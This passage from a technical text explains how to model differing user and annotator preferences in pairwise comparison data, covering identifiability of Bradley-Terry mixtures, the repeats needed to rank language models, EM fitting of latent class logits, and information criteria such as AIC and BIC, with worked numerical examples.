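They also tested the value of a third option on simulated users with three personalities. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each had 30% of the users. Each user chose once among phrases describing behaviour, and an EM algorithm then trained a separate language model for each class. When users chose from three phrases, the best model for each of the opposed groups predicted 58% of that group's preferences, compared with 52% and 55% when they chose from two. For the third group, choices from two phrases did slightly better,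 at 65% against 63%.

The improvement is modest compared with the 76% and 77% that the method achieved for the opposed groups when it was given each person's group. A choice from three phrases also provides more information than a choice from two, so identification may not explain all of the gain.

### Items without attributes

In some datasets the options are items with no measured attributes, such as five chatbots, and each class has its own utility for each item. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that single comparisons do not identify a mixture of two or more Bradley-Terry models over such items. With two classes, adding choices from sets of three does not make the mixture identifiable.

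Their counterexample is a population in which every class values all the items equally except one. With two classes, the three unknowns are the special item's utility in each class and the share of people in the first class. Choices from pairs give only one informative number, how often the special item wins. Choices from sets of three give a second, and choices from sets of four a third. Zhao and Xia show that choices from sets of two, three and four together do identify two classes when there are at least four items. Rankings of each person's top three items are also enough. A ranking is similar to repeated choices because it records several preferences of the same person.

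This is compatible with Fox and colleagues' finding that three options were enough, because continuous attributes provide a new choice probability for every combination of attribute values, while a fixed set of items provides only a limited number of choice probabilities.

The counterexample is also unusual. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with at least five items and data on every pair, single comparisons identify a two-class Bradley-Terry mixture for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never land in that set. Statisticians call this property generic identification. When each choice is from a set of three, four items are enough.

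Five items are needed because four give fewer equations than unknowns. Each pair of items gives one equation. Only differences in utility matter, so with five items each class has four free utilities. Two classes and one class share make nine unknowns, and five items form ten pairs. Four items give seven unknowns but only six pairs. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so the proof also needed algebraic geometry and a computer check of one worked case.

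Zhang and colleagues do not address sample size. Two equal groups with opposite utilities lie in the exceptional set, and a population close to that one would require a very large sample because all its win rates would be near 50%. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that many other cases remain open.

All four results in the table assume an unlimited number of people who each make one choice.

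| Result | Options per choice | What describes an option | Tastes allowed | Do the data identify them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Three or more | Continuous attributes | Any distribution with well-behaved moments | Yes |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Two | Attributes | Any distribution | No |
| Zhao and Xia | Two, or two and three | A free utility per item | Two classes | Not for every parameter value |
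| Zhang and colleagues | Two, with five or more items | A free utility per item | Two classes | For almost every parameter value |

### How many repeats an average requires

Attributes and classes both link a person's answer on one question to other answers. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) assume no such link and let each user assign any utility between 0 and 1 to each language model on each task. They aim only to rank the models by average utility, a more modest goal than recovering the distribution of tastes.

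The researcher draws many contexts, each consisting of one user and one task. In each context the user compares the same two models $d$ times, and the user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with a known scale $\mu$. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. How large must $d$ be if the number of contexts is unlimited?

An obvious method is to estimate the utility difference in each context by maximum likelihood and average the estimates. Since true differences cannot exceed 1, the method cuts larger estimates back to 1. When the true difference is 1, the estimates can therefore only be too low, and their average is biased downward by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$. Averaging over more contexts does not remove this bias. Reducing it below $\Delta$ can take on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats.

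Aiyer and Shao's better methods need a number of order $\log(1/\Delta)$. Two of them start from the series

$$v = \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

where $v$ is the utility difference in a context and $p$ the chance that the user picks the first model. The term $p^k$ is the chance of picking it $k$ times in a row, which $d$ repeats can estimate without bias for every $k$ up to $d$. The only bias comes from the terms beyond $d$. The bound on that bias shrinks with each extra repeat at least by the factor $\sigma(\mu)$, which is 0.73 for $\mu = 1$. If $\Delta$ becomes 30 times smaller, 11 more repeats are enough, whereas the obvious method can need 900 times as many.

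No method can improve on logarithmic growth. Because $d$ repeats reveal only the first $d$ moments of $p$, Aiyer and Shao can construct two populations that share these moments but rank the two models in opposite orders. The possible gap between such populations depends on how closely a polynomial of degree $d$ can approximate the log-odds, and the approximation error falls exponentially with $d$.

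The constant multiplying the logarithm depends heavily on $\mu$. At $\mu = 5$, the strongest preferences lead to the same choice with probability $\sigma(\mu) \approx 0.993$, and halving the bias bound of the series takes about 100 more repeats. The error of the best polynomial halves about every four repeats. A third method, which recalibrates the maximum likelihood estimates, can take advantage of this smaller error, but its guarantee requires more contexts.

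Few contexts need the full number of repeats. One of the two series methods stops at a random point in each context and gives later terms more weight when it reaches them, so that they count correctly on average. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per context, although some contexts took more.

Existing data fall short even of this. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 dataset from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. One user's votes will also usually concern different prompts. Asking users to judge the same comparison again brings back the problem of memory. Generating fresh answers from the same two models would reduce that problem, but differences in quality between one answer and the next would then add to the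 random error.

### What anonymous data cannot supply

Without identifiers, we cannot even rank options by average utility. The previous section showed this for the logit, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to every continuous model of choice, even with only two options and two types of people, so changing the assumption about the random error would not solve the problem.

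The same paper considers the less ambitious goal of correcting the pooled model approximately, using the variance across people of the utility difference between two answers. It proves that no M-estimator can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous comparisons. M-estimators minimise an average loss over the observations, and include maximum likelihood and nearly all neural network training.

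Pairs of comparisons by the same person remove the obstacle. Let $J_1$ be the probability that one person, asked twice, picks the first answer both times, and $J_2$ the probability of picking the first answer and then the second. Their sum is the first answer's overall win rate. With $\bar v$ for the mean utility difference, the proposed estimate of the variance is

$$\frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar v)^2}.$$

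The numerator is the variance of $p$, and the denominator converts it into units of utility. The conversion treats the logistic curve as a straight line, which is inaccurate when tastes differ a lot. In the population split between 0.9 and 0.1, $J_1$ is 0.41 and $J_2$ is 0.09, so the estimate is 0.16/0.0625, or 2.6, while the true variance is 4.8.

The method trains a network to predict the joint probability of the outcomes of any two comparisons by the same person. It then gives the network the same comparison twice, so no person has to answer the same question again. The accuracy of this prediction depends on how well the network generalises to repeated comparisons, which may be missing from its training data.

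An exact solution is possible with more information about the annotators. Suppose one person of every type labels each comparison. Given that they are unanimous, the odds that they all pick the first answer equal $\exp(\sum_u v_u)$, where $v_u$ is the utility difference for type $u$. Training on only the unanimous comparisons therefore recovers average utility. The paper proves that with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the language model directly must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores keeps those comparisons, but requires knowing which type each annotator belongs to.

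### Checks before fitting

1. Identifiers. Each choice should carry a code for the person who made it, and the code should stay the same from one session to the next. If one person has several codes, repeats disappear from the data. If several people share an account, their differences look like one person's inconsistency.

2. Choices per person. The whole distribution matters, because an average of three can mean that most people chose once and a few chose hundreds of times. Two choices each can reveal variances, while estimating a particular person's tastes, or assigning that person to a class, takes more. Someone who picks the longer answer 90% of the time will do so in all five of five comparisons with probability 59%, and if length is the only attribute, the maximum likelihood estimate of that person's coefficient is then infinite.

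3. Variation in attributes. An attribute contributes nothing when both answers in a pair have the same value of it. If the longer answer is always the more accurate one, no number of choices will separate the two tastes. The matrix of attribute differences should have full rank, both in the whole sample and, where the aim is to estimate individuals separately, for each person.

4. Overlap of items. When items have free utilities, Fang and colleagues explain, a chain of comparisons must connect every item to every other, or their utilities have no common scale. People need to overlap too. If one group of annotators sees only code and another only poetry, a difference in how much they like long answers could come from the people or from the tasks. Giving all annotators a common set of questions, with a few of them repeated some days later, makes it possible to tell.

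## Fitting a latent class model

A latent class model has two sets of unknowns, the taste coefficients of each class and the class shares. If researchers knew which class each person belonged to, they could count the members and fit an ordinary logit to each class. Because they don't, they have to estimate memberships and tastes together. The log-likelihood of a latent class model can have many local maxima where the search may stop short of the best fit, while an ordinary logit's has none.

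### The likelihood

As before, the probability of person $n$'s choices within class $c$ is the product of the logit probabilities $L_{nt}$ of the options chosen on each occasion $t$,

$$K_n(\beta_c) = \prod_{t} L_{nt}(\beta_c).$$

Averaging over the classes with shares $\pi_c$, taking logarithms and adding up over people gives the log-likelihood,

$$LL = \sum_n \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c K_n(\beta_c).$$

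Computing $K_n$ requires an identifier for each person, but software may run without one. The Stata program *lclogit2* (Yoo, 2020) treats each choice as coming from a different person unless the user supplies an identifier.

Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, say that independence between a person's choices within a class may be a strong assumption when a survey asks each person a series of similar questions. They asked 274 New Zealand drivers to choose between types of road 16 times each, and fitted a model with three classes. Dividing their coefficients shows that drivers in one class (27% of the sample) would pay about 42 cents to spend one percentage point less of the trip with another vehicle close behind. Drivers in the second class (32%) would pay about 6 cents, and those in the third (41%) about 2 cents.

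### The EM algorithm

Maximising the log-likelihood directly is difficult because the sum inside the logarithm ties the parameters of all the classes together. The EM algorithm avoids this by alternating between memberships and tastes. Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, gives these steps:

1. Choose starting values for the shares and for each class's coefficients.
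2. Use Bayes' theorem to compute each person's membership probability for each class,
$$h_{nc} = \frac{\pi_c K_n(\beta_c)}{\sum_{c'} \pi_{c'} K_n(\beta_{c'})}.$$
3. Replace each class share with the average of its membership probabilities.
4. Fit a separate logit for each class to everybody's choices, giving all of person $n$'s choices the weight $h_{nc}$.
5. Return to step 2 with the new values, and stop when they settle.

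Suppose each annotator chooses five times between a longer answer, A, and a shorter one, B. In the starting values, class 1 picks A with probability 0.8, class 2 picks it with probability 0.3, and the classes are equally large. For someone who picked A in four of the five choices, $K_n$ is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 in class 1 and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0057 in class 2. The class shares cancel because they are equal, so the membership probability for class 1 is 0.0819/(0.0819 + 0.0057), or about 0.94. The table shows three more people.

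| Choices of A | $K_n$ in class 1 | $K_n$ in class 2 | Membership in class 1 | Membership in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.3277 | 0.0024 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0819 | 0.0057 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0205 | 0.0132 | 0.608 | 0.392 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.0013 | 0.0720 | 0.017 | 0.983 |

The membership probabilities for class 1 add up to 2.55 out of four people, so its share rises from 50% to 64%. We refit class 1 by weighting each person's choices by their probability of belonging to it. The weighted number of A choices is 0.993 × 5 + 0.935 × 4 + 0.608 × 3 + 0.017 × 1, or about 10.5, out of 5 × 2.55 = 12.8 weighted choices. The new probability of picking A in class 1 is therefore 83%. The same calculation for class 2 gives 2.5 out of 7.2, or 34%.

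If A is one unit longer than B and length is the only attribute, each class's coefficient is the logarithm of its odds of picking A. The pass moved these coefficients from 1.39 to 1.56 and from −0.85 to −0.67, and raised the log-likelihood from −12.32 to −12.11. With several attributes, the coefficients can't be calculated directly from the odds in this way, but any logit program that accepts weights can refit them.

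A pass can never lower the log-likelihood. For any positive weights $h_{nc}$ that add up to one for each person,

$$\log \sum_c \pi_c K_n(\beta_c) \;\geq\; \sum_c h_{nc} \log \frac{\pi_c K_n(\beta_c)}{h_{nc}},$$

because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when the weights are the membership probabilities at the current parameters. Steps 3 and 4 then hold the weights fixed and maximise the right-hand side, summed over people. The log-likelihood must rise at least as much. The right-hand side also splits into one part for the shares and one for each class's coefficients, which is why the classes can have separate refits.

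The EM algorithm slows as it approaches a maximum, so it is easy to stop too early. Train ran 50 passes for every model, and the log-likelihood rose by less than 0.05% over the last ten. For his eight-class model, with a log-likelihood of −6,254, that limit still allows a rise of about 3 points, which is not negligible. Yoo's program can also require the coefficients to have settled before it stops. EM does not produce standard errors, so Yoo suggests passing its estimates to a conventional gradient-based routine that computes them. If that routine changes the estimates noticeably, EM had not finished.

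### Letting traits predict membership

The shares can differ from person to person. The usual way to allow this is a second logit, in which a person's observed traits $z_n$, such as age or occupation, predict the class:

$$\pi_{nc} = \frac{\exp(z_n^\top \theta_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(z_n^\top \theta_{c'})}, \qquad \theta_C = 0.$$

We must set $\theta_C$ to zero because only differences between classes matter. In the EM algorithm, $\pi_{nc}$ replaces $\pi_c$, and fitting this second logit replaces step 3. The logit's outcomes are fractions, so someone with memberships of 0.94 and 0.06 counts as 94% of an observation of class 1 and 6% of one of class 2.

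Traits matter most when a person has made few choices. Suppose a person's traits imply a 20% chance of class 1 instead of 50%. If they chose A four times out of five, this lowers their membership probability for class 1 from 94% to 78%. If they have made only one choice, and it was A, the probability falls from 73% to 40%. For an annotator who has made no choices, the membership probability depends only on traits.

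Traits in the membership logit also describe the classes in terms that marketers or transport planners can use. But in *A systematic comparison of continuous and discrete mixture models*, Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2007) note that observed traits sometimes fail to explain membership, and they fit constant class shares instead. Each trait in the membership logit must also have one value per person. If income changes between two choices, Yoo suggests letting it modify the taste coefficients, for example by adding income times cost as an attribute.

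In the membership logit, the log-odds of belonging to one class rather than another change linearly with each trait. Sfeir, Rodrigues and Abou-Zeid (2021), in *Gaussian Process Latent Class Choice Models*, replaced this linear function with a Gaussian process, a method for learning a function without fixing its form in advance. In two studies of travel choices, this improved the fit and the prediction of new choices. The change also made it harder to tell which traits lead to which class.

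### Local maxima and starting values

EM converges to a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest one. For example, suppose 100 annotators each make 50 choices between a longer and a shorter answer. Forty of them pick the longer answer 95% of the time, 30 pick it half the time, and 30 pick it 5% of the time. A model with two classes has to combine the middle group with one of the other two.

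| Where the middle group goes | Class that prefers longer answers | Class that prefers shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| With the people who like short answers | 40% of people, pick longer 95% of the time | 60% of people, pick longer 28% of the time |
| With the people who like long answers | 70% of people, pick longer 76% of the time | 30% of people, pick longer 5% of the time |

Both solutions are local maxima. The one in the first row has a log-likelihood about 70 points higher, but a search that reaches the other will stay there. Once the search has put the middle group in the same class as the people who like long answers, nearly all the group's members have membership probabilities close to one for that class, and each refit keeps them there. A developer who ran the program once could conclude that 70% of annotators prefer longer answers.

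Starting every class from the same coefficients is worse. Each person's choices are then equally likely under every class, so everyone's membership probabilities equal the starting shares and every refit returns the pooled logit. In the four-person example, both classes would pick A 65% of the time, and the log-likelihood would stay at −12.95.

Train avoids giving every class the same starting values by dividing the sample into as many groups as there are classes and fitting a logit to each group. The groups are used only to produce different starting values, not to estimate the classes. But if the division is random and the sample is large, the logits will be nearly identical, and the search will start close to the pooled solution. Drawing the coefficients at random from a wide range gives more varied starting values.

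The standard remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the solution with the highest log-likelihood. If one start in five leads to the best solution, ten starts will all miss it 11% of the time and 20 starts about 1% of the time. Nobody knows the true success rate, but it is reassuring when several runs reach the same best value. Repeated runs take far more compute when each class has its own neural reward model than they do for a logit with a few attributes.

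Researchers also build models up one class at a time, using the estimates from each model as part of the starting values for the next. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, point out that a six-class solution gives little guidance on where to start a seventh class. They suggest starting it at the average of the six classes or at the coefficients of a plain logit, and making several attempts at each step. Building up also provides a check on the search. A model with an extra class can always reproduce the smaller model by splitting one class into two identical ones, so a lower log-likelihood means the search failed to find the maximum.

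### Other ways a fit can fail

**Vanishing and duplicate classes.** Combining steps 2 and 3 shows how a share changes in one pass:

$$\pi_c^{\text{new}} = \pi_c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{K_n(\beta_c)}{P_n}, \qquad P_n = \sum_{c'} \pi_{c'} K_n(\beta_{c'}).$$

A class shrinks if, on average, it fits people's choices worse than the current mixture does. If each pass multiplies its share by 0.8, a share of 10% falls to about 1% in ten passes. The class's coefficients then depend on very few people. A share of exactly zero stays at zero, and Hess and colleagues advise against starting shares of 0 or 1.

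Sometimes two classes end up with nearly the same coefficients instead. Hess and colleagues saw signs of this in a Danish survey where people chose between a cheaper trip and a faster one. In one sample of shopping trips, a two-class model gave 79% of people a value of time of about 14 kroner an hour and the rest about 103. With three classes, the large group split into 46% at 10 kroner and 39% at 24, but the log-likelihood rose by only 0.8. Models with more than three classes collapsed to simpler ones. Rerunning the estimation from new starting values can recover a class that shrank because of poor ones. If the class vanishes every time, the data probably do not support it.

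**Extreme coefficients.** If every member of a class always picks the longer answer, the class's length coefficient has no finite estimate, as would be true for one such person, so the reported value depends on when the program stopped. The signs are a coefficient that grows with every pass while the log-likelihood barely changes, and a huge or missing standard error. An extreme value can still be informative. In a study of San Francisco Bay Area travel, Vij and Krueger estimated a cycling constant of −23 for 64% of people, and interpreted this to mean that those people do not consider cycling at all.

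Small classes also produce coefficients with implausible signs, such as a preference for higher prices. Train's data came from 508 Californian car buyers who ranked three vehicles in each of up to ten sets. The wrong sign appeared on 3 of 56 coefficients with eight classes and on 22 of 175 with 25 classes. Researchers can restrict the sign, drop the attribute from the affected class, or give all classes the same coefficient on some attributes.

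Another remedy is a weak prior, which acts like a few extra observations and keeps estimates away from extremes. In the program Latent GOLD, settings called Bayes constants control the prior's strength. Statistical Innovations' *Boundary, identification and local solution issues*, a tutorial for the program, cautions that the prior can make an unidentified parameter identified. The estimate then comes from the prior, and the program's usual warning may not appear.

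**Swapped labels.** The likelihood does not determine which class is number 1, so an eight-class solution can appear in 40,320 different orders with the same fit. This is harmless in a single run but distorts each class's averages across runs. Train computed standard errors by bootstrap, refitting the model to samples drawn with replacement from the original people. The price coefficient in class 1 was −2.4 with a standard error of 7.0, while the average over all eight classes was −3.7 with a standard error of 0.5. If two classes swap labels between samples, their standard errors grow even though the model has not changed. Sorting the classes by a coefficient that differs clearly between them can help. Population means and variances avoid the problem because they do not depend on the order.

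Comparing runs from different starts helps to tell these problems apart.

| Log-likelihoods | Coefficients | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | At least one run reached a lower maximum or stopped early |
| Equal | Equal after reordering the classes | Swapped labels |
| Equal | Different in any order | The data do not identify the model |

More starts help only in the first case. In the last, the researcher needs different data or a simpler model.

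### Fixing the support points in advance

Most of these difficulties come from having to estimate each class's coefficients. One can instead fix a large set of coefficient vectors beforehand, usually a grid, and estimate only the share of people at each point. Train calls each point a class, though there may be hundreds of thousands, and the aim is to approximate the whole distribution of tastes.

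The computer calculates $K_n(\beta_c)$ once for each person and grid point. Each pass then updates the membership probabilities and averages them over people to get the new shares, with no logits to fit. The log-likelihood is concave in the shares because the probability of each person's choices is a weighted sum with the shares as weights. Every local maximum is then a global one, so equal starting shares are good enough. Labels cannot swap because the points do not move, and leaving positive price coefficients off the grid prevents price coefficients with the wrong sign.

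Train's largest grid, over seven coefficients, had 233,280 points and took 31 minutes to fit. His 20-class model with free coefficients took just under 30 minutes. Data from 508 people cannot determine the share at each grid point, so the useful results are summaries such as means, standard deviations and histograms.

Even the summaries depend on how far the grid extends. In a version with 10,000 points, Train doubled the range of every coefficient. The mean coefficient went from −4.6 to −6.5 for purchase price and from −1.9 to −2.6 for fuel cost, while the log-likelihood improved by only 4 points. When he doubled the range for fuel cost alone, its mean went to −2.1 and the others hardly moved. The relative importance of fuel cost therefore depended partly on the range chosen beforehand. Train had set the original range from a latent class model with free coefficients, so using a grid did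 not entirely avoid the harder problem of fitting such a model.

Vij and Krueger estimate the grid from the data. The researcher decides how many values each coefficient can take, and the EM algorithm estimates those values and the share of people at every combination. In their Bay Area study, three coefficients had two values each and four had four values each, which makes 2³ × 4⁴ = 2,048 classes. These classes share 22 coefficient values, while 2,048 unrestricted classes would need 14,336.

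A grid also makes it easier to add classes. Moving from three values of a coefficient to four should not change the ends of its range much, so the old solution is a good starting point. But if the points can move, the fit can again get stuck at a local maximum. Vij and Krueger tested this with ten random starts on data from 590 people. In a 2,048-class model with unequally spaced values, the estimated value of time in a vehicle averaged $12.30 an hour, with a standard deviation of $0.90 across runs. For cycling time, the average was $39.10 and the standard deviation $11.00. They describe the estimates as quite stable, which is reasonable for time in a vehicle but too favorable for cycling. Equal spacing reduced the standard deviation for cycling to $1.10 but made the distribution less flexible.

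Other methods avoid estimating a separate share for every grid point. Train (2016), in *Mixed logit with a flexible mixing distribution*, uses a logit formula to describe how the shares vary with the coefficients, so the number of parameters does not grow with the number of points. The researcher still has to choose the range of the coefficients. *A Conditional Gradient Approach for Nonparametric Estimation of Mixing Distributions* treats the fit as a convex optimisation problem and needs no preset grid, because it adds support points one at a time where they improve the likelihood.

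A full grid becomes impractical as the number of varying coefficients grows. With only two values per coefficient, 10 coefficients require 1,024 classes and 20 require more than a million. A grid could therefore describe how annotators differ over length, tone and a few other measured attributes, but not over the thousands of features inside a neural reward model.

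## Choosing the number of classes

The EM algorithm fits whatever number of classes the researcher specifies. Adding a class never lowers the best attainable log-likelihood, so fit alone can't determine how many classes to use. Researchers need a rule for deciding when the improvement in fit justifies the extra parameters, and the common rules often give different answers.

### Why the likelihood-ratio test fails

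Statisticians usually compare a model with a larger one that contains it by taking twice the difference in log-likelihood and looking it up in a chi-square table, with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. If each class has seven taste coefficients, a second class adds eight parameters (seven coefficients and a class share), and the 5% critical value is 15.5.

The chi-square distribution applies only if the smaller model corresponds to a single point in the interior of the larger model's parameter space. A two-class model can reduce to one class in two ways, and neither meets this condition. If the second class has a share of zero, the model lies on the boundary, because shares cannot be negative. The second class's coefficients then have no effect on the likelihood. If both classes have the same coefficients, the likelihood is the same whatever their shares.

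Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and a researcher fixes the coefficients of a second class and estimates only its share. In about half of all samples, the estimated share and the test statistic are both zero. In the rest, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. But the fitting program searches over all possible coefficients and keeps the best, so the actual test statistic is the largest of many such statistics. Its distribution depends on the attributes and on how many choices each person made, and standard tables don't cover it.

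A bootstrap version replaces the table with simulation. To test two classes against three, the researcher fits both models, generates artificial datasets from the two-class fit, and fits both models again to each. The p-value is roughly the share of artificial datasets in which the third class improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data. With 99 artificial datasets and 20 random starts per fit, one comparison takes 99 × 2 × 20 = 3,960 runs of the EM algorithm, or 11 hours at ten seconds a run. Using fewer starts is risky because, if the searches on artificial data miss the best three-class solution more often than the search on the real data, the artificial improvements are too small and the researcher chooses too many classes.

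Sarstedt (2006), in *Sample- and segment-size specific Model Selection in Mixture Regression Analysis*, wrote that few programs offered the bootstrap test because it required a lot of computation. The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test is quicker and uses an approximate distribution for the statistic, but Sarstedt notes that a 2003 critique found analytic inconsistencies in the test.

*Universal Inference* (2019) proposes a test that needs neither a table nor artificial data. The researcher divides the people into two halves, fits the larger model to the first half and the smaller model to the second, and computes both log-likelihoods on the second half. At the 5% level, the test rejects the smaller model if the larger model's log-likelihood is higher by at least ln 20, about 3.0. If the smaller model is true, the ratio of the larger model's likelihood to the true likelihood averages at most 1 on fresh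 data, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. Fitting the smaller model to the second half can only raise its likelihood there, which makes rejection rarer.

The drawback of split tests is lower power. In simulations with mixtures of normal distributions, *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) found them markedly more conservative than an ordinary likelihood-ratio test, in a case simple enough for the ordinary test to work. However, *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) proves that, in one dimension, the split test can detect a mixture as close to a single normal distribution as the ordinary test can, up to a constant factor.

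### Information criteria

Most researchers avoid testing and use an information criterion, which adds a penalty for parameters to the fit:

$$IC = -2\,LL + A\,p, \qquad p = CK + (C-1).$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $K$ the number of coefficients in each, and $p$ the total number of parameters. The researcher chooses the number of classes with the lowest value. The common criteria differ only in $A$:

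- AIC (Akaike's information criterion) uses $A = 2$.
- AIC3 uses $A = 3$.
- BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) uses $A = \ln N$, where $N$ is the sample size.
- CAIC (consistent AIC) uses $A = \ln N + 1$.

AIC estimates how well a model would fit new data. Because the estimates partly fit noise, each parameter raises the log-likelihood on the current data by about half a point and lowers it on new data by about the same amount. The log-likelihood therefore overstates the fit to new data by about one point per parameter, so AIC adds 2 per parameter to $-2\,LL$. This calculation relies on the same conditions as the chi-square test, so it is unreliable when the model has more classes than it needs.

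BIC approximates the probability of the data under each model, averaged over a prior on its parameters. If two models are equally plausible beforehand and their BIC values differ by $d$, the odds in favour of the model with the lower BIC are roughly $e^{d/2}$. In *Sensitivity and Specificity of Information Criteria*, Dziak, Coffman and colleagues find little theoretical basis for AIC3, despite its fairly good record in simulations, and no clear advantage of CAIC over BIC.

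If a fixed set of candidates includes the true model, the probability that BIC chooses the smallest correct one approaches 1 as the sample grows. The probability that AIC chooses too large a model does not fall to zero. Keribin proved in 2000 that the BIC result holds for mixtures, but only under strong conditions. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) proposes modified versions.

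Entropy-based criteria also penalise classes that overlap. With $h_{nc}$ for person $n$'s membership probability in class $c$, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_n \sum_c h_{nc} \ln h_{nc},$$

which is zero when every membership is certain. The normalised entropy criterion (NEC) divides $E$ by the improvement in log-likelihood over a single class. ICL-BIC adds a similar measure of uncertainty to BIC:

$$\text{ICL-BIC} = \text{BIC} - 2\sum_n \ln \max_c h_{nc}.$$

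If each of 300 people had a largest membership probability of 0.95, the extra term would be 31, and at 0.85 it would be 98. Adding this term suits a company that must assign each customer to a segment, but it is less suitable for estimating the distribution of tastes, since real groups can overlap.

### A worked example

Suppose 300 people make a series of choices, and a researcher fits one to four classes with seven coefficients each.

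| Classes | Log-likelihood | Parameters | AIC | AIC3 | BIC | CAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2100 | 7 | 4214 | 4221 | 4240 | 4247 |
| 2 | −1980 | 15 | 3990 | 4005 | **4046** | **4061** |
| 3 | −1962 | 23 | 3970 | **3993** | 4055 | 4078 |
| 4 | −1952 | 31 | **3966** | 3997 | 4081 | 4112 |

AIC is lowest with four classes, AIC3 with three, and BIC and CAIC with two. Each extra class adds eight parameters, so it lowers a criterion with a penalty of $A$ per parameter only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $8A/2 = 4A$. This threshold is 8 points for AIC, 12 for AIC3, 22.8 for BIC and 26.8 for CAIC. The second class adds 120 points, which is enough for all four criteria. The third adds 18, enough only for AIC and AIC3, and the fourth adds 10, enough only for AIC.

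AIC and BIC measure fit to the data in the same way but penalise each extra parameter by different amounts. By BIC's approximation, the odds favour two classes over three by about 120 to 1. By AIC, the three-class model should fit new data better.

*Many, more, most*, a study of adolescents in residential care, shows the same pattern in real data. Each extra class added 12 parameters, so it had to raise the log-likelihood by more than 12 points to improve AIC and by more than 18 to improve AIC3. The fourth class raised it by 22 points and the fifth by 15. BIC was lowest at three classes, AIC3 at four and AIC at seven. The researchers chose four because the bootstrap test rejected three classes but not four, and because the four classes made clinical sense.

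### Should BIC count people or choices?

If each of the 300 people made ten choices, $N$ could be the number of people, 300, or the number of choices, 3,000. Using 3,000 raises the penalty per parameter from 5.7 to 8.0, so an extra class must improve the fit by 32.0 points instead of 22.8. The third class in the example adds only 18 points, so BIC selects two classes either way. If it had added 28, BIC would select three classes with $N = 300$ but two with $N = 3{,}000$.

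The derivation of BIC only partly supports using either the number of people or the number of choices as $N$. The penalty $\ln N$ reflects how fast information about a parameter accumulates. A person belongs to one class however many choices they make, so information about the class shares grows with the number of people. If memberships are clear, information about a class's coefficients grows with the number of choices its members make. With 300 people making ten choices each, this reasoning gives a penalty near $\ln 300$ for a share and at most about $\ln 3000$ for a coefficient.

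If the number of people grows while the number of choices per person stays fixed, the difference between the two penalties does not change, so both versions of BIC are consistent. In samples of ordinary size, simulation results support counting people. Brochado and Martins (2020), in *Determining the number of components in mixture regression models*, counted individuals, and BIC still chose too few classes in 40% of their datasets and too many in only 2%. Counting all five or ten observations per individual would have made the penalty even heavier.

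The difference becomes large when a few people make many choices. *A Comparison of Model Selection Procedures for Latent Class Discrete Choice Models* (Broers, 2018) uses data on 3,292 cracker purchases by 136 households, so $\ln N$ is 4.9 if $N$ counts households and 8.1 if it counts purchases. For 300 annotators with 1,000 comparisons each, it is 5.7 or 12.6. A researcher who reports BIC should say which count it uses and check whether the other would change the number of classes chosen.

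### Andrews and Currim's simulations

Marketing researchers rarely justify their choice of criterion. Of the 32 marketing articles that Sarstedt reviewed, 25 used BIC, eight used AIC and two used AIC3, and 28 gave no reason for their choice. Finding out which criterion works requires data where the true number of classes is known, which in practice means simulated data.

In 2003, Andrews and Currim compared seven criteria for choosing the number of classes in choice models, including the log-likelihood on a validation sample, in *A Comparison of Segment Retention Criteria for Finite Mixture Logit Models*. They simulated 864 datasets of household purchases, like those that supermarket scanners record. They varied seven features of the data, which Tuma and Decker (2013) list in *Finite Mixture Models in Market Segmentation*.

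| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| True number of classes | 2 or 3 |
| Mean separation between classes | 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 |
| Households | 100 or 300 |
| Mean purchases per household | 5 or 10 |
| Options per purchase | 3 or 6 |
| Error variance | 1.645 or 50% higher |
| Size of the smallest class | 5–10%, 10–20% or 20–30% |

These values form 288 combinations, with three datasets for each. The standard Gumbel error in the logit has a variance of 1.645. Raising this variance by half has the same effect as dividing all taste coefficients by 1.22, so households choose less consistently. In nearly all conditions, AIC3 selected the true number of classes more often than the other criteria did.

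Andrews and Currim also ran a companion study of regression models, with 1,728 datasets, and AIC3 again performed best. *How collinearity affects mixture regression results*, by Becker, Ringle and colleagues, reports that AIC in that study found the right number of classes 59% of the time, too few 10% of the time and too many 30% of the time. The corresponding rates in Becker and colleagues' own regression simulations were similar when the attributes were uncorrelated, at 52%, 3% and 44%.

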